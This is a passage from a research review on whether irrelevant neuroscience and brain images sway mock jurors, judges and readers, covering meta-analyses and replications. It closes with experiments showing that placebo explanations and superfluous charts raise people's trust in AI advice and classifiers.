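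Such evidence has since become common. According to one estimate that Aono's team cites, lawyers introduced neuroscientific or genetic evidence in about 5% of American murder trials and 25% of death penalty trials in 2012. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and legal scholars proposed ways to limit that risk. Hafdahl (2016) describes two of these proposals in *Opposing Experts, Relative Judgments, and the Reemergence of the Neuroimage Bias*. Dumit wanted experts to describe scans without showing them, while the law professor Neal Feigenson suggested showing jurors several different images so that they would look at each more critically. Both proposals assume that seeing an image persuades jurors more than hearing the expert's testimony alone.

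Real trials can't test that assumption, because nobody knows what Hinckley's jury would have decided without the scan. In a mock-jury experiment, people read case summaries that differ only in the evidence, then choose a verdict or a sentence. Participants therefore make a decision, though its consequences are imaginary, instead of rating an article as they did in the earlier research. Unlike that research, these experiments can also include evidence from an opposing side for jurors to compare.

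### Testimony and picture together

Gurley and Marcus (2008), in *The Effects of Neuroimaging and Brain Injury On Insanity Defenses*, gave 396 people a murder case in which the defendant had either a psychotic disorder or psychopathy. Half the participants learned of MRI scans showing that he had a brain lesion. Half of this group, and half of the other participants, learned that a car accident had injured his brain. Each kind of evidence made a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity more likely.

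The experiment can't separate the effect of the scans from the effect of the testimony that came with them. Jurors who saw the scans also heard experts explain that the defendant had damage to his prefrontal cortex and that such damage makes impulses harder to control. Jurors who didn't see the scans never heard this explanation, even if they knew about the car accident.

Neuroscience testimony can influence a verdict without any picture. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision‐Making*, had 330 people read about a man accused of killing his wife and a neighbour. In some versions, an expert reported that fMRI, a polygraph or thermal imaging of the face showed the man was lying when he denied it. Jarrett (2011), in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*, reports that 76% of participants found him guilty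 after reading about the fMRI test, compared with 47% to 53% for the other versions, including the one with no lie detection.

If the researchers divided participants equally among the five versions, the increase of about 26 percentage points has a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 42. But the effect disappeared in the version where the expert admitted under cross-examination that the method was unreliable. All the participants were students, and they may have had a good reason to trust fMRI more than the polygraph, which has a reputation for being unreliable.

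### What the picture adds

Researchers have to compare jurors who hear an expert describe a scan with jurors who hear the same testimony and also see the scan to isolate the effect of the picture. *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), by Schweitzer, Michael Saks and colleagues, made this comparison in four experiments with a nationally representative sample of 1,476 people eligible for jury service. Adina Roskies, a member of the team, had earlier warned that people might treat brain images like photographs. The defence argued that a brain defect had left the defendant unable to form the intent that the crime required (*mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty state of mind).

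Adding images to the testimony did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or judgements of blame, either in the individual experiments or when the researchers pooled them. Aono and colleagues report that, in the pooled results, testimony with an image reduced guilty verdicts by 12% compared with no neuroscience testimony, while testimony alone had no significant effect. But guilty verdicts did not differ significantly between testimony with and without an image, so these results don't show that the image caused the reduction.

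Schweitzer and Saks also tested the insanity defence, in an assault case with 1,170 participants. Jurors who read a neurologist's testimony and saw an MRI scan were more likely to accept that the defendant was mentally ill or insane than jurors given no expert testimony, but the scan added nothing to the effect of the testimony. Jurors' stated preferences seem to be a poor guide to what will change their verdict. Baker and colleagues note that participants who hadn't seen a brain image rated it as the evidence that would have helped them most, ahead of DNA and eyewitnesses.

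Aono's team reviewed later experiments with 419, 758 and 896 people, which also found that images had no effect beyond that of testimony. In the largest, participants watched the expert on video, which is closer to a real trial than reading a summary. Testimony, with or without an image, tended to reduce death sentences for at least some defendants and to increase insanity verdicts, but it rarely changed ordinary verdicts or the length of prison sentences. Aono's team suggests that jurors give brain evidence more weight when the decision is about the defendant's mental health.

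### Death sentences

In 2012 Edith Greene and Brian Cahill published an experiment in which 208 people decided whether a man who had murdered his cellmate should receive the death penalty. In every version of the case, an expert diagnosed the man with psychosis. In some versions the expert added neuropsychological tests that suggested damage to the front of the brain, and in others the expert also showed brain images. The prosecution's expert described the man's risk of future violence as either high or low.

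For the low-risk defendant, brain evidence made no difference. Aono and colleagues report that jurors were 12 times less likely to sentence the high-risk defendant to death when they heard about the tests than when they heard only the diagnosis, and 22 times less likely when they also saw the images. The difference between hearing about the tests and also seeing the images was not significant. If these figures are odds ratios, as is common in such analyses, and 60% of jurors would have chosen death after hearing only the diagnosis, then about 11% would have chosen it after hearing about the tests and about 6% after also seeing the images. With roughly 35 people in each condition, that is a difference of about two jurors. According to a commentary in Discover, all the jurors were psychology undergraduates, who may value psychological test scores more than other people do.

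*The impact of neuroimages in the sentencing phase of capital trials* (Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2014) is the main exception to the null results for pictures. Its two online experiments, with 825 and 882 people, varied the defendant's diagnosis, the kind of expert evidence, his future dangerousness and which side presented the evidence. Images reduced death sentences and judgements of responsibility for a defendant with psychopathy. For one with schizophrenia, images increased judgements of responsibility, while neuroscience testimony without images reduced death sentences.

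Saks's team also found that expert evidence without images tended to move jurors away from the side that presented it, while evidence with images moved them towards that side. This would matter to lawyers if it were reliable, but the design makes it hard to be sure. Three diagnoses, four kinds of evidence, two levels of danger and two sides give 48 combinations, or about 18 people in each if an experiment included them all. With so many possible interactions, it is also more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. For the first experiment, Aono's team lists no effect of images on death sentences beyond the effect of testimony, and does not interpret the odd result for schizophrenia because nobody has replicated it.

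### Looking differently and judging differently

A picture could also change how jurors read a case without changing what they decide. In the eye-tracking experiment by Baker's team, students read about an assault case with either a bar graph or a scan of the defendant's brain. Students who saw the bar graph looked at the caption more. Verdicts and recommended punishment did not differ between the two groups, and no measure of where or how long students looked predicted either one.

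The scan did affect one judgement. Students who saw it thought the defendant more likely to reoffend if he went untreated (6.24 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale, a *d* of about 0.7). Differences in gaze did not explain this. A more likely reason is that the scan showed a large dark area missing from a normal brain, which looks permanent, whereas the graph showed reduced activity, which might recover. Students who noticed this had a reasonable basis for thinking the defendant in the scan was more likely to reoffend.

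### When two experts disagree

Schweitzer's earlier experiments with research summaries had suggested that a brain image persuades people mainly when they can compare it with something less impressive. A trial with opposing experts provides such a comparison. Ware, Jones and Schweitzer advised in *Neuroimagery and the Jury* that an expert who testifies after another should bring brain images. Two forensic psychologists disagreed in a reply in the same journal, arguing that experts should concentrate on sound assessments instead of their opponents' tactics.

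Hafdahl tested the idea directly in a master's thesis that Schweitzer supervised. The 408 mock jurors considered an assault case in which the defence expert reported reduced activity in the defendant's frontal lobe. When only this expert testified, showing the results as a brain image rather than a graph made no difference. When a prosecution expert also testified that the defendant's brain was normal, jurors favoured the side with the image. They recommended more severe punishment when the prosecution had the image (4.47 on a seven-point scale) than when the defence did (3.70), a difference of about *d* = 0.5.

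The image did not affect verdicts, but nearly everyone found the defendant guilty, so there was little room for an effect. Hafdahl also tested six outcomes and found differences in ratings of punishment and criminal responsibility. Only the punishment difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

A civil case with 240 participants produced a different pattern. The plaintiff claimed chronic pain after a car accident, and experts for the two sides disagreed about his fMRI results. Jurors found for the plaintiff 65% of the time when his own expert had the brain image and 71% when the defence expert had it, but only 39% when both experts used graphs. Perhaps any brain image made the pain seem real, even one presented as evidence against it. But Hafdahl made the comparison with two graphs only after the planned comparison had found nothing, so this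 explanation needs to be tested in a new experiment.

### The double-edged sword

Legal scholars call brain evidence a double-edged sword because it can help and harm the same defendant. If a damaged frontal lobe made a man violent, he seems less to blame, but he may also seem more likely to be violent again. A juror who considers both might leave the sentence unchanged. If each juror considers only one, some might give shorter sentences and others longer ones. In either case, the average sentence would show no effect.

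In *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) measured the two effects separately. They told 330 people about a man found guilty of sexual assault and asked how long he should spend in prison, and then in involuntary hospital care. Each answer could range from zero to four years.

| Expert finding | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Total (years) |
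|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.95 | 1.99 | 2.94 |
| Impulse control disorder | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.30 |
| No mental health problem | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |

The man with the tumour received the shortest prison term and the longest hospital term. His total confinement was almost the same as the healthy man's, so an experiment that measured only total time would have missed the effect. Participants may have given him a longer hospital term because they thought he needed care. Fear does not seem to explain it, because they rated him as slightly less dangerous than the man with the disorder.

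Perricone, Baskin-Sommers and Ahn (2022), in *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives*, showed how opposite effects can cancel out in a single measure. Most of their 784 participants first read that prisons in the country concerned served one particular purpose. All of them then sentenced a man for a violent assault, read testimony about his genes and his small amygdala, and sentenced him again.

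| Purpose of prison | Sentence before testimony (years) | Sentence after (years) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | 13.07 | 12.53 | −0.54 |
| Public safety | 13.15 | 13.98 | +0.83 |
| Rehabilitation | 12.15 | 12.77 | +0.62 |
| None stated | 14.16 | 13.41 | −0.75 |

Every change was significant, but the average change across all participants was only about 0.05 years. Everyone read the testimony, which also mentioned that the man had been in trouble with the law since his teens, so the experiment does not show that neuroscience alone caused the changes. Someone concerned with public safety could reasonably have lengthened the sentence because of that history.

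Judges respond to biological evidence too. In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state trial judges a case about a man with psychopathy. The average sentence was 12.83 years when the judges read a biological explanation of his condition and 13.93 years when they did not, according to Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It*. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes a replication with German judges, in which the average prison sentence did not change. When the prosecution presented the biological evidence, however, 23% of the judges ordered commitment to a psychiatric hospital, compared with 6% otherwise. Guillen Gonzalez's own experiment with 317 German law students found no difference in sentences or type of custody.

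The legal scholar Deborah Denno calls the double-edged sword a myth. In her sample of 553 real criminal cases, prosecutors used neuroscience to argue for harsher treatment in only 7%. That is good evidence that lawyers seldom use neuroscience against defendants deliberately, but neuroscience presented by the defence could still frighten a jury.

### Whether the influence is a mistake

Brain evidence about a defendant is often relevant, because courts consider whether he intended the act, could control himself and remains dangerous. A juror who becomes more lenient after learning of a tumour may be reasoning well, whereas irrelevant neuroscience gives readers no reason to rate a circular explanation higher. An effect on a verdict therefore does not show that neuroscience misled anyone, and a mock trial usually has no correct sentence to compare with the jurors' choice.

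Some of the influence of brain evidence may still rest on a mistake. Allen and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Stephen Morse's argument that people wrongly excuse behaviour merely because they learn of a physical cause, when all behaviour has physical causes. Perricone's team suggests the opposite, that the error may lie in judgements made without neuroscience, when people forget that the brain is involved. The experiments can't show which judgement is fairer.

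A better test would describe the same impairment in psychological terms to some jurors and in neuroscientific terms to others. Allen's experiment came close, but it compared a tumour with an impulse control disorder, which are different conditions. In an experiment by Marshall and colleagues that Aono's team reviewed, 400 people read about a murderer with psychopathic traits. Some read a psychiatrist's account of his poor impulse control and lack of guilt, and others read a neuroscientist's account of low activity in his amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex. The recommended prison sentences did not differ. Schweitzer and Saks's team likewise found that jurors were more persuaded that a defendant lacked control over his actions by neuroscience than by clinical psychology, but their verdicts did not differ.

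## 2023 and 2024: the pooled record and the latest replication

By 2023 researchers had published dozens of experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, with results that ranged from large effects to none. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), a meta-analysis also published in *Public Understanding of Science*, pooled them. It included any study that compared material with and without neuroscience and recorded a rating or a judgement. The analysis covered 60 experiments from 28 publications, and the 13,088 participants included readers of circular explanations, viewers of brain images and mock jurors.

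### The average effect and the spread around it

The average effect was a *g* of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. The prediction interval is much wider, from −0.22 to 0.72, which implies that the true effects of different experiments have a standard deviation of about 0.23, nearly as large as the average. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven is below zero and about one in seven is above 0.5. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a new experiment will find unless one also knows what kind of experiment it is.

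Bennett and McLaughlin also report an *I*² of 87.2%, an estimate of the share of variation between results that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. A high value can partly reflect large samples, because chance variation shrinks as samples grow. The prediction interval shows more directly how much the effects differ.

Eight experiments were outliers, and excluding them lowered the average effect by about a fifth, to 0.20. If every experiment counted about equally, those eight must have averaged about 0.6. Bennett and McLaughlin excluded them when they later compared different kinds of experiment.

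### Designs and materials

They had planned two of these comparisons before they saw the results. The first was between experimental designs. Within-subjects experiments averaged 0.28 and between-subjects experiments averaged 0.18, a significant difference. This fits what Schweitzer's team found with brain images in 2013, when an effect appeared only once readers could compare.

Jargon from other sciences shows a similar pattern. Cruz and Lombrozo added invented technical words to circular explanations in two experiments. When each person read one explanation with jargon and one without, the jargon raised satisfaction by about 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. When each person saw only one version, presented as a social media post, the increase was about 0.29 points. The second experiment also dropped a question that drew attention to the jargon, so showing each person only one version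 may not account for the whole difference. The effect still appeared in conditions closer to everyday reading, as it did in the meta-analysis.

Part of the difference in the meta-analysis could come from the two ways of standardising a within-subjects result. Dividing by the spread of the differences between each person's two scores turns an effect of 0.18 into 0.28 if the scores correlate at about 0.8, but only into 0.20 if they correlate at 0.6. The choice of method would therefore explain the whole gap only if the correlation were high.

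The other planned comparison was between text and brain images. Experiments with text had a stronger average effect. This agrees with the 2013 replications by Michael and colleagues, in which the text effect was nearly four times the size of the image effect. It isn't independent confirmation, however, because those replications are part of the literature the meta-analysis summarises.

Pooling also can't fix a weakness in the comparison between text and images. Experimenters who used text mostly asked about satisfaction, while those who used images mostly asked about agreement or verdicts, so the different questions could explain the gap in results. The best evidence that the material also matters comes from the students in Fernandez-Duque's research, who judged both text and images on the same scale. The text accounted for almost all of the increase in their ratings.

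### Satisfied readers and persuaded readers

The size of the effect varied most with what people had to judge. It averaged 0.28 in experiments on satisfaction or felt understanding and 0.09 in experiments on agreement. Effects on jury verdicts were also weaker than those on satisfaction.

An effect of 0.28 means that a random reader shown neuroscience scores higher than a random reader not shown it about 58% of the time. For an effect of 0.09, this falls to 53%, close to chance. A between-subjects experiment needs about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28, and about 3,900 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.09.

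The experiments in the meta-analysis averaged about 218 participants. A between-subjects experiment of that size would detect an effect of 0.28 a little over half the time and an effect of 0.09 about one time in ten. This could explain much of the apparent contradiction in the literature. Even if both effects were real and constant, researchers who asked about satisfaction would often have detected an effect, while those who asked about agreement usually would not have.

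Bennett and McLaughlin say they noticed the split by outcome "serendipitously", after they had the data. This finding needs more caution than a planned one, because 60 experiments can be divided in many ways and some divisions could show a significant difference by luck. The split also overlaps with the one between text and images, because the questions readers were asked tended to vary with the materials they saw. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same explanation, with or without neuroscience, and asking a random half of the readers how satisfying it is and the other half whether they believe it.

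There are still good reasons to take the difference seriously. Hook and Farah's experiments and Michael's had already suggested that images have a negligible effect on agreement. Irrelevant material can also change how well people think they understand things unrelated to the brain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. They became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

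In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, a 2023 summary on the journal's blog, Bennett and McLaughlin write that the effects on people's sense of satisfaction, familiarity and understanding are typically small or moderate and "don't lead to objective changes in understanding". Ikeda's experiments had also found that brain images raised people's sense of understanding without changing their test scores.

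Cruz and Lombrozo compared felt understanding with performance in a different way, and found that jargon raised people's expectations of their own explanations much more than it improved those explanations. Participants read circular explanations with or without jargon, predicted how highly others would rate their own explanation of the same phenomenon, and then wrote one. Only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. The people who wrote the other 78% had predicted ratings 0.79 points higher on a seven-point scale than readers of plain explanations had. When 421 new participants rated the explanations, this jargon-free group scored only 0.14 points higher than those written by readers of plain explanations, which was not a significant difference.

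That analysis was exploratory, and the new participants judged quality by impression, without any test of accuracy. They rated the explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those by readers of plain text, so the jargon may have misled them too.

### What could have inflated the average

Bennett and McLaughlin did not preregister the meta-analysis by publishing a dated plan before they began, so readers have to take their word for which comparisons they planned. It is reassuring that they labelled the most striking comparison an accident, but a public plan would also have fixed smaller decisions, such as which experiments to include and when to treat one as an outlier.

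The most important of Bennett and McLaughlin's decisions was probably to use the strongest condition when a study had several. If "strongest" means the largest result, this favours conditions whose results were inflated by chance. For example, if two conditions both have a true effect of 0.20, and their estimates are independent with standard errors of 0.15, the larger estimate will average 0.28. Even if "strongest" means the most neuroscience, the pooled figure describes the effect under favourable conditions, and a typical mention of the brain may have a smaller effect.

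Publication bias, the tendency of researchers or journals to publish significant results more often than null ones, could also have inflated the average. A funnel plot can help detect it by showing each experiment's effect against its precision. Large experiments should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small experiments with weak results are missing, one side of the funnel is thinner. Bennett and McLaughlin's plot was lopsided, and they report evidence of publication bias.

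A funnel plot can be lopsided because small experiments really do have larger effects, owing to differences in design. In several of the smaller experiments in this literature, students compared explanations and rated how satisfying they were, while in some of the largest, mock jurors gave verdicts. In the meta-analysis, satisfaction ratings and within-subjects designs were associated with larger effects, so some of the asymmetry could reflect these differences rather than missing studies.

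Bennett and McLaughlin also calculated a fail-safe number, which estimates how many unpublished null results would have to exist before the pooled effect stopped being significant. A large number is supposed to show that hidden studies can't explain the result. In the original version, by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, each experiment contributes a score *Z*, its effect divided by its standard error. For *k* published experiments,

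N = (sum of all *Z*)² / 2.71 − *k*.

This offers weak protection, as an extreme case shows. Suppose that neuroscience had no effect at all, that researchers ran 1,200 experiments, and that journals published only the 60 that reached significance in the expected direction, as 5% would by chance. The published *Z* scores would average about 2.06, and

N = (60 × 2.06)² / 2.71 − 60 ≈ 5,600.

By the fail-safe formula, it would take 5,600 hidden null results to overturn the effect, even though the effect appeared only because 1,140 experiments were hidden. The formula wrongly assumes that the hidden results average exactly zero. Once the 60 luckiest experiments are published, the rest average slightly below zero, and together they cancel the published effect. The formula also addresses only whether an effect exists, so it can't be used to tell whether an average of 0.25 should be 0.15.

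A better safeguard against publication bias is to look at experiments that would have interested a journal whatever their results. Michael's team published its five repetitions of the original text experiment alongside ten mostly null results for images, so there is little reason to think it selected the text results for their success. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of text on satisfaction.

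For brain images, publication bias may even have shifted to favor null results. McCabe and Castel's finding was famous by 2012, so a failure to replicate it was worth publishing. Gruber and Dickerson, Hook and Farah, Schweitzer and colleagues, and Michael and colleagues all published null results within about two years. A single correction for publication bias across the whole literature could therefore be too small for some groups of experiments and too large for others.

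Effects in psychology commonly shrink when other researchers repeat the studies. In *Eleven years of student replication projects*, Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) collected 176 replications by Stanford graduate students. Where they could compare standardised effects, the median fell from 0.61 in the original studies to 0.28 in the replications. The fall from about 0.9 among the first novices in 2008 to about 0.34 in Michael's text experiments is proportionally similar.

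In the Stanford collection, replications of within-subjects studies averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), compared with 0.36 for between-subjects studies. Within-subjects designs were more common in some areas of psychology than in others, so the difference may not come from the design alone. Still, it suggests that the larger effects in within-subjects studies of irrelevant neuroscience are not a reason to trust those studies less.

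### Whether readers have become harder to impress

Some researchers had suggested that the image replications failed because the public had grown used to brain scans. If so, effects should have become smaller over the years. In Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis they tended to, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Even a clear decline over time would have been hard to interpret. The earliest experiments were small and had probably exaggerated their effects, and many later ones were larger or tested brain images and verdicts, which produce weaker results, so effects would have fallen even if readers had not changed. The absence of a significant trend also doesn't show that readers stayed the same, because differences between experiments could have hidden a moderate change.

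Repeating the same test every year avoids most of these problems, and a classroom exercise in Göttingen comes close. Students there have rated the same explanation of the curse of knowledge since 2008. Väth and colleagues saw no systematic change between 2008 and 2022 and attribute the differences between classes mainly to chance. But the 887 students were spread over 13 years, so each version of the explanation got only about 17 ratings a year, and a gradual change would have been hard to see. Adding neuroscience also barely raised the ratings when all the years were pooled, so the exercise is a poor test of whether the effect has faded.

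In 2025, Wilson and colleagues could not reproduce the preference for explanations that draw on more basic sciences, and they again raised the possibility that readers have changed. But they compared their result with a single study from 2016, and a weak original effect would explain the difference just as well.

### An online replication with six levels of expertise

The classroom results surprised the Göttingen team, so they ran a larger study online. They used all 18 of the original findings, in German and English. Each person read four of them: one with a good explanation, one with a circular explanation, and one of each with irrelevant neuroscience added. They rated the quality of each explanation from −3 to +3. The neuroscience was always in a separate sentence, so the explanation itself was worded the same with and without it.

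Väth and colleagues preregistered the study but departed from the plan in several ways. They had hoped for 1,000 people but ran out of time at 584, of whom 430 gave at least one rating. They had intended to use only people who rated all four explanations, but included the others to make the most of the smaller sample, which gave them 1,624 ratings. This change seems harmless, because analyzing only the 386 people who rated all four gave much the same results. They also moved the neuroscience into its own sentence after registering the plan.

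The study improves on the 2008 paper mainly by testing differences in expertise directly. Väth's team put six levels of expertise into a single statistical model and found that the effect of neuroscience fell as expertise rose (*p* < 0.001).

The table below shows the size of that change, calculated from the model's published coefficients. An odds ratio of 2 means that adding neuroscience doubles the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means that neuroscience lowers ratings.

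| Highest level of expertise | People | Odds ratio for added neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree in general | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

In the same model, replacing a circular explanation with a good one had an odds ratio of 2.0. So for readers whose education had ended with high school, an irrelevant sentence about the brain helped an explanation about as much as a real reason did. For someone of average expertise in this sample, the effect of neuroscience corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.2, close to the pooled estimate.

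The estimates in individual rows are less certain than they look. Väth's team assumed that the effect changes in a straight line with expertise, so the figure for each group depends partly on all the others, and the true effect might drop suddenly at one level. The ranking also combines general education with knowledge of neuroscience. The added sentence appears to have almost no effect on people with a science degree, which would suggest that broad scientific training is enough to resist it. But the straight-line model could produce that result even if only neuroscientists resisted. Participants came through links on social media, websites and email lists, so those with little education may not be typical of people with that level of education.

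Väth's experts gave lower ratings to both good and circular explanations when they contained neuroscience, whereas the experts in the 2008 study had marked down only the good ones.

The study did not confirm the well-known original finding that neuroscience helps bad explanations in particular. The effect of neuroscience did not differ significantly between good and circular explanations, and the three-way interaction the team had predicted between quality, neuroscience and expertise did not appear either. With 430 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But Fernandez-Duque's experiments and Weisberg's 2015 experiment on length had also found similar effects on good and bad explanations, so there is now more evidence against a special boost to bad explanations than for one, at least for neuroscience.

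The effect is less worrying because neuroscience may not specifically make circular explanations harder to spot, and people at every level of expertise still rated good explanations higher. The small gap between the ratings is more worrying. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, compared with 0.88 and −0.28 in the original study. Some people with several years in academia gave a circular explanation two or three points out of a maximum of three. Expertise did not significantly improve people's ability to tell the two kinds apart, although it changed how they reacted to the neuroscience.

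This last result conflicts with a 2019 experiment by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor. According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in that experiment rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap three times as wide. Väth's team lists several differences from earlier work that might matter, including the second language, the edited wording and the small number of ratings per person.

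The choice of finding affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did. Some of the 18 findings received much higher ratings than others, whichever explanation came with them. The curse of knowledge item also produced the same unusual result online as it had in the lecture hall. Among participants with roughly the students' level of education, adding neuroscience lowered ratings of the good explanation by more than half a point and barely changed ratings of the circular one. The classroom setting therefore probably did not cause the odd result. Either this item is poorly suited to showing the effect, or readers with some scientific education resist the effect. An experimenter who tests only a few items can easily get an unrepresentative result.

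### A new result for brain images in court

In May 2025, Reese, Jones and colleagues at the University of North Carolina Wilmington reported a new mock-trial experiment in *Seeing, Believing, and Misunderstanding*. They showed participants expert psychological testimony in a death penalty case. The testimony was either strong or weak, and came with or without brain images. Participants' ratings of the expert and of the defendant's impairment differed less between strong and weak testimony when there were images.

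This is close to what Weisberg's team found in 2008 with text, when neuroscience narrowed the gap between good and bad explanations. Most earlier mock-jury experiments did not test whether a picture makes jurors less sensitive to the quality of testimony. They compared testimony with and without a picture and usually found no difference in verdicts. But if a picture raised ratings of weak testimony and lowered ratings of strong testimony by the same amount, the average would not change.

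The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a conference presentation, and the published summary gives no sample size or averages. A smaller gap could mean that images made weak testimony look better, made strong testimony look worse, or both. The study measured ratings of the expert and the defendant, which in earlier experiments often changed without any change in the sentence or the verdict. A replication that reports all four averages and the sentences jurors chose would show whether images make it harder to recognise poor testimony.

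## 2019 to 2026: experiments with uninformative explanations of AI systems

People who take advice from an AI system can seldom check how it reached that advice, so designers often attach an explanation, such as a sentence giving a reason or a chart of the factors that counted most. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether such explanations raise trust even when they contain nothing useful. Their experiments resemble those on irrelevant neuroscience, but in many of the AI experiments the added material told people something about the system, so higher trust was not always a mistake.

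### Empty reasons

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% agreed when she said she had to make copies, which added no information. Langer's team proposed that people examine the content of a reason only when something prompts them to.

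Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations in a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app asked for the mother's details and then recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebo ones. For example, the placebo explanation for requesting the mother's details was that they were "necessary for the algorithm", while the real explanation was that the algorithm used them to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs.

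| Response | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests because the groups were small. The difference in trust between people given placebo explanations and people given none is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.005), but the difference in their salad choices could be (*p* = 0.09). Groups of ten are also too small to show that placebo explanations work as well as real ones. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations, compared with three after placebo ones.

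The placebo text about lunch also gave people a weak reason to choose the recommended meal, which the group without explanations did not have. It stated, without support, that the meal would give the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

Later experiments produced mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes one in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when they seemed to come from a human. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), no kind of explanation raised people's reported trust. Adding an explanation lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time, while only explanations that misrepresented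 how the classifier worked lowered trust in one that was right 76% of the time. People put little trust in a classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation came with it.

Some of the explanations in that experiment were random, so people could see that they made no sense. A placebo explanation can work only if it looks sensible, as the irrelevant neuroscience used in 2008 did.

### Satisfaction without learning

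Shymanski's team ran its own experiment with 189 people, who chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone saw the correct answer after each of ten practice problems. One third also received a useful explanation from an AI agent, and another third received a placebo explanation. In one problem, the useful explanation was that the person would live a long time and should therefore claim late to get larger monthly payments. The placebo was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, which only restates the answer, as the circular explanations of 2008 did.

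Participants then solved ten more problems without help. Those who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebo explanations and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and placebo explanations was significant, with a *d* of about 0.6. But participants were equally satisfied with the agent after useful and placebo explanations.

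The satisfaction score is only a rough measure of what people thought of the explanations, because two of its three questions were about whether they had enjoyed the agent. On a separate score for how much the explanations had helped, the useful ones did somewhat better (a standardised difference of 0.30, *p* = 0.09), so people may have noticed part of the difference in quality. The experiment is good evidence that people can like an agent that teaches them nothing. It doesn't show that an empty explanation pleases them more than none, since placebo explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice problems than no explanation did.

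### Superfluous charts for a discriminatory model

The closest AI counterpart to adding irrelevant material to a bad argument is an experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). Trust junk is material that raises trust in an AI system without helping people judge it. Correll's team built a deliberately unfair model from records of 20,000 people who had taken the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was still right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%).

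The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to one of three versions of the explanation:

- The baseline version, which 28 people saw, named the university where computer scientists had developed the model and gave the candidate's profile and the model's prediction.
- The second version, which 27 people saw, added figures on the model's accuracy.
- The full version, which 28 people saw, also added histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

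Everything on the page was correct. But the histograms covered every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used grades and test scores when it used only race and gender. The page also showed similar candidates' real results instead of the model's predictions for them, which hid that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

Each person judged whether eight candidates would pass. Those who saw the full version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They also followed the model more often when it was wrong. They rated their satisfaction with the explanation at 34.2 on average, compared with 26.4 for the others, and their trust in the model at 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. The published test results imply an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.8 or 0.9 for each of these differences.

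Like the 2008 experiments, this one had small groups and may have overestimated its effects. The 95% interval for the effect on trust runs from about 0.3 to 1.4.

The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. People in the baseline group rated the model as less fair across races than people in the other groups did (3.9 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.035). Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly, and the difference for race would not be significant after correcting for the four questions asked.

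In their written answers, 12 of the 28 participants in the baseline group mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more information. Nobody fully worked out what drove the predictions. Only three people, one from each group, were partly right, and two of them named race but also family income, which the model did not use. One participant praised the model for having no racial or gender bias.

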